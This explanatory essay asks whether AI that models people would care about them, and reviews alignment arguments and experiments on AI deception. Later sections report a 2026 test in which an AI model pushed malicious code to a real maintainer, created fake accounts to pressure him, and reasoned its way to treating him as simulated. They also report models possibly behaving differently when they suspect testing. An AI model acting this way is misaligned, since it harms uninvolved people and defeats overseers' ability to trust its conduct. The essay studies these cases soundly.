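Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, reaches a hopeful conclusion by another route in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), starting from how much everyday life depends on predicting what others want. Two people carrying a table across a room usually know without speaking who should take which end, and shoppers know what the clerk expects of them. Sotala proposes that we make these predictions by simulating other people, and that caring adds a reward when the simulated person gets what they want.

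This is close to the abstract desire that Yudkowsky thought was too elaborate for evolution to have produced. Sotala has no interest in dolls, but he is happy when a friend who collects them finds a new one, because he can predict that she will be happy. His simulation of her already represents what she wants, so his brain needs no separate definition of wanting. Sotala agrees with Soares that evolution shaped the complicated rules for when people feel kindness and when they feel envy or fear, but he thinks the motive itself is simple. An AI that predicts people well enough to follow their instructions might already have most of what it needs to care about them.

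A reader pointed out that the same reasoning would make almost any goal look easy. A capable AI will also understand what people mean by "not killing everyone", so one could say it only needs a small extra part to make it value that. The extra part is the unsolved problem, since nobody has specified it or shown that it would keep working in unfamiliar situations. Even if researchers found a network's representation of human preferences, they would still have to work out what reward would make the network care about those preferences.

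Sotala answered that simulating someone's preferences may be more natural for a network to learn than one particular rule. He pointed to language, which turned out to need little more than a large network and enough text. But he said he did not know which combination of design and reward would produce caring, and he presented the idea as a direction for research. He also warned that an AI might learn to care about only one person or group.

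### What the human mechanism might be

Byrnes has tried to explain what turns prediction into caring in humans. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into regions that learn during life and regions, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contain innate drives such as hunger. He proposes that one innate circuit in the second group produces both compassion and spite. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, calls one of the circuit's outputs "Sympathy Reward", which makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad. If the circuit classes the other person as an enemy, the feelings reverse, so the enemy's suffering feels good.

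The proposal has to explain why experience doesn't teach people that a friend's pain is harmless to them. In Byrnes's example, genes can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a big spider, but not one that directly detects a spider out of view. If the brain issued a penalty only while the spider was visible, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would soon learn that hidden spiders were fine. He suggests that a learned predictor can trigger the innate circuit when someone merely thinks about a spider. The thought then brings a real penalty, so the reward model has nothing to unlearn.

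In the same way, the thought of a suffering friend would trigger a real penalty even when the friend is far away. This is the last row of the table, where the innate circuit supplies the −3. Getting from empathy to sympathy would then take more than Yudkowsky supposed, because a mind that copied another's state would also need a circuit that kept attaching reward to it. The circuit is still a hypothesis, and Byrnes supports it mainly by showing how much of everyday social life it would explain.

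Byrnes's account would explain why sympathy fails so easily. On this account, the penalty shrinks or vanishes when people pay no attention to the sufferer, think of them as unimportant or less than a person, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. Because the penalty is unpleasant, it motivates people to do these things as well as to help. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps looking at a suffering friend. He explains this partly by a separate reward for being someone others would admire.

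## Whether an AI that understands people would care about them

### The paperclip maximizer

Millidge and Byrnes argue about minds that learn from reward. The machine in "Sympathetic Minds" doesn't work that way. Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximizer, an expected utility maximizer whose only measure is the number of paperclips. It takes the action with the highest value, which it calculates as follows:

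value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action × paperclips in the outcome)

People affect the machine's calculation only by changing how likely each outcome is. A factory owner's anger matters if it makes him likely to cut off the supply of wire, so the machine has a reason to predict his anger accurately, but no reason to care about it for its own sake.

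In an example with invented numbers, the machine shares a factory with people. Cooperating with them yields 80 expected paperclips, while seizing the factory yields 950 but reduces the people's welfare by 10 units. The machine's calculation doesn't include their welfare, so it seizes the factory if it can. If a failed attempt would leave it with no paperclips, it would cooperate only until its chance of success passed about 8.4%, because 8.4% of 950 is roughly 80.

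Suppose its makers had given it some concern for people, so that each unit of welfare counted as *L* paperclips. Seizing the factory would then be worth 950 − 10*L*, which is less than 80 only if *L* is above 87. With *L* at 50, the machine would care about people somewhat but would still take their factory.

Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer isn't yet powerful enough to do whatever it wants, so it tries to keep people well disposed toward it. It might even smile when it makes paperclips, which would help it manipulate anyone who thinks of it as a friend. To imagine how it sees people, he suggests picturing oneself as a useful machine with levers, shaped more like a woodsaw than a human. Some levers make the machine produce coins, and others might make it fire a bullet. The machine has an internal state, so the operator must pull the levers in the right order. An operator could become an expert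 on such a machine without ever wondering how it felt.

### Kind parents and detached levers

Today's language models learn from human writing, and developers then reward them for some kinds of answers, so they are not hand-built maximizers. This difference matters to Yudkowsky's argument that a paperclip maximizer couldn't feel happy at a human smile. He says happiness belongs to reinforcement learning, while a maximizer just calculates which action is best. Since language models are trained partly by reinforcement, his argument doesn't rule out something like happiness in them, but it doesn't show that they have any either.

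Training on human writing gives a second reason for hope. A network that has learned to continue that writing has learned a great deal about how kind people behave, and might have picked up their kindness too, as children do. Yudkowsky had argued against an older form of this idea in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (Read the Sequences, 2008). The title comes from a television show he had only heard about, in which a starship captain finds an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He pries a lever off the alien ship and takes it home, and his own ship can then pass through asteroids too.

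Yudkowsky thinks people who hope to raise a kindly AI in a loving family make the captain's mistake. Good parenting makes a child kind only because the child has inherited machinery that responds to it. A fish raised by Mormons would not become a Mormon, and a paperclip maximizer raised by loving parents would still be a paperclip maximizer. A trait that depends on the environment also requires more complicated machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs a way to sense the cold as well as a way to grow the fur. He concludes that programming an AI to be nice unconditionally would be easier than programming it to become nice when people treat it well.

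This argument applies only partly to language models. In 2008 Yudkowsky had in mind programmers who would write the machinery line by line, whereas training changes a network's internal connections until its output resembles what people wrote. Training therefore builds machinery rather than just activating what is already there. But it favors any machinery that produces the right text, and several kinds could. A network might write a comforting reply because something in it works toward the reader's good, or because it is good at predicting what a comforting person would write.

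*Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, an online post about Anthropic's AI model Claude, argues for the second explanation because Claude has neither the evolutionary history nor the brain structure behind human empathy. It compares Claude to an actor who shadows a grieving man for a week and learns to copy him so well that no outsider can tell them apart. A doctor then offers to cure the man's parent for $100,000, which is all the man has, and he pays at once. The actor gets the same offer and refuses, because he was only hired to play a part.

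One reader objected that the actor keeps his money because he has a life of his own, whereas a network trained only on text has no hidden goals behind its performance. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it is less reassuring about finished products. Developers go on to train these networks on coding and other long tasks, which may give them goals unrelated to the caring character.

Another reader asked how the argument fitted with the "emotion vectors" of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are patterns of activity inside the model for particular emotions. The post's author answered that one would expect a network trained to imitate human emotion to represent emotions internally. These representations matter to the argument only if they affect what the model does. Researchers can check this by strengthening or weakening a pattern and watching for changes in behavior. Even a pattern that affects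 behavior might not amount to sympathy, since one resembling fear could make a model cut corners on a task without giving it any concern for others. Sympathy in Yudkowsky's sense would require a pattern that is triggered by another person's distress and leads the model to do something about it.

### Whether AI might be slightly kind

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted Soares's point that broad concern for others doesn't arise automatically. He disputed the further claim that AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their materials. By kindness he meant only a willingness to use a tiny share of one's resources to give weaker creatures what they want.

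In the factory example, the machine makes 870 fewer paperclips if it spares the people, so *L* has to be large. But suppose a far more powerful machine expected to make a billion paperclips and could preserve the same 10 units of welfare by making one fewer. Any *L* above 0.1 would then be enough. Christiano had this kind of case in mind, where an AI gives up almost nothing by leaving people alone.

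Humans are the only known highly intelligent species, and Christiano estimated that they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on the preferences of weak creatures. He found it strange to be confident that AI would spend less than a trillionth. He argued that minds produced by evolution or training have many untidy preferences, and that a few of these may be kind, since there is little pressure to remove such small preferences. He also thought that the usual explanations of human kindness had counterparts in AI. Networks learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward the networks for treating users well. He conceded that a network would eventually lose its kindness if it trained long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

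Soares replied that "giving weak creatures what they want" could mean many things, most of them bad for people. An AI might grant wishes in a way that left only the most careful wishers alive and well. He also asked whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. A sufficiently capable AI could work out which kind of help humans would endorse, but it would need a reason to choose that kind. He doubted that even humans were kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if they met a young alien civilization, they would try to teach it the meaning of friendship before they simply gave it what it wanted. An AI willing to devote a few resources to people might likewise prefer to use them for something similar to giving people what they want, but not the same.

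Christiano is more convincing about probability, because a list of the accidents that made humans kind doesn't show that different accidents won't make other minds kind. Soares is more convincing about how much slight kindness would be worth. As another participant noted, people spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare and vastly more on eating animals. A small *L* protects people only where an AI would gain little by harming them.

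### Training for overlap

Some researchers have deliberately tried to build something like empathy into AI. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, trained language models to process statements about others more as they process statements about themselves. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar named Bob wants to steal it, and the model has to suggest a room to him. The researchers ran both prompts through the network, measured how much the resulting activity in one layer differed, and adjusted the network to reduce that difference.

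They then tested the models on a story in which a cheap object is in one room and an expensive one in another. In the story, Bob asks where the expensive object is, but the model wants it for itself. Sending him to the cheap object counts as deception.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When told to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
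| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

In a treasure-hunt story that the training hadn't covered, the two larger models' deception also fell from about 100% to zero, while Mistral's fell only from 100% to 99.7%. General ability declined little, with Gemma's score on a standard conversation test falling from 8.8 to 8.4 out of 10. Whether overlap caused the improvement is less certain, because the researchers' first measure of overlap across Gemma's network did not change, and they found an increase only when they looked at a different set of layers.

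By telling Bob the truth, the model loses the object and helps him get what he wants, so the result is consistent with concern for him. But the training could have produced it without any concern. A network that answers a question about Bob much as it would answer one about itself will point him to the room it would have chosen. The models could still distinguish Bob from themselves, since they correctly identified where he believed an object was at least 95% of the time. In this story, though, the room Bob wants is also the one the model would choose. A better test of caring would use a person whose wishes differ from the model's goals, or someone whom the truth would hurt.

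The researchers also trained a simple game-playing agent that earned rewards for luring a second agent into a trap. Overlap training made it behave much like an agent with no incentive to deceive, even though the reward for deception remained. But the researchers kept pushing the two representations together throughout this training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the overlap would last once they stopped. Byrnes doubts that spillover would last.

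In a master's thesis, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for overlap that appears without special training. Wyrick used networks with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 50 neurons each, far smaller than a language model. The networks learned to choose moves for Frog, who crosses rough ground with a partner, Toad. Either can run out of energy and get stuck, which the game treats as distress, and neither can get far without the other.

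In one network with two layers of 17 neurons, four neurons in the first layer became more active when either character was in distress. Their strongest shared connections led to a neuron that made Frog leap forward, which got him off the rough ground but did nothing for Toad. A second pathway made Frog help, and relied entirely on neurons that distinguished Toad's distress from Frog's. A third pathway used both kinds of neuron and also made Frog help. The neurons that mirrored distress could therefore contribute to helping, but Frog could also help without them, and their clearest effect was to make him protect himself.

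Wyrick had labeled the best move in each of about six million game positions, including those in which Frog should help, and the networks learned to reproduce the labels, so their helping is not evidence of a motive. Mirroring peaked early in training, when a network had just become competent, and then declined as its play improved. The decline fits Byrnes's view of spillover, although these networks learned from labels rather than rewards.

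### Knowing about harm and going ahead

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a more serious case by accident. In July 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required retrieving hidden data from a simulated network. Internet access was on, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer didn't accept it, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behavior "a severe form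 of dishonesty."

Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", as if the maintainer were a character in the exercise, so it might have mistaken a person for part of the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They started from the model's summary of its work so far, just before it submitted the code, and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some trials they let the model continue, and in others they asked it about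 the situation.

After about four additions of information about the person, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the exercise. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

This is close to what Yudkowsky warned about. The model could recognize that someone would be hurt, but that didn't change what it pursued. However, its answers to direct questions don't show what it was considering as it worked. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Sympathetic people also hurt others when they are too absorbed in a task to think about them.

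When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking otherwise. It cited a file meant for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, though the year was 2026. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favored conclusions that let a model finish its task, though they had little direct evidence about the training.

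A paperclip maximizer would not need such excuses, because harm to a real maintainer wouldn't count against the attack. The excuses suggest that the difference between a real person and a simulated one mattered somewhat to Mythos 5, perhaps only as a rule to get around. Byrnes describes something similar in humans, who escape the discomfort of sympathy by persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine. Alternatively, the model may have learned to write excuses from people who make them.

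The researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and ran eight models through them to test whether the behavior was limited to one incident. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its responses when it did not.

| Model | Attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
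| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate is not always reassuring. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its output included a claim that the results it was getting were fabricated.

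The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment.

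Even a real improvement might not mean that the newer models care more about people. All the scenarios were cybersecurity exercises with stated limits, and the researchers counted "out of scope" and "harmful" as a single reason for stopping. A model that stopped because the attack broke the rules would look the same in the results as one that stopped because it would hurt a stranger. To tell them apart, researchers would need scenarios in which the rules permit an action that would clearly hurt someone.
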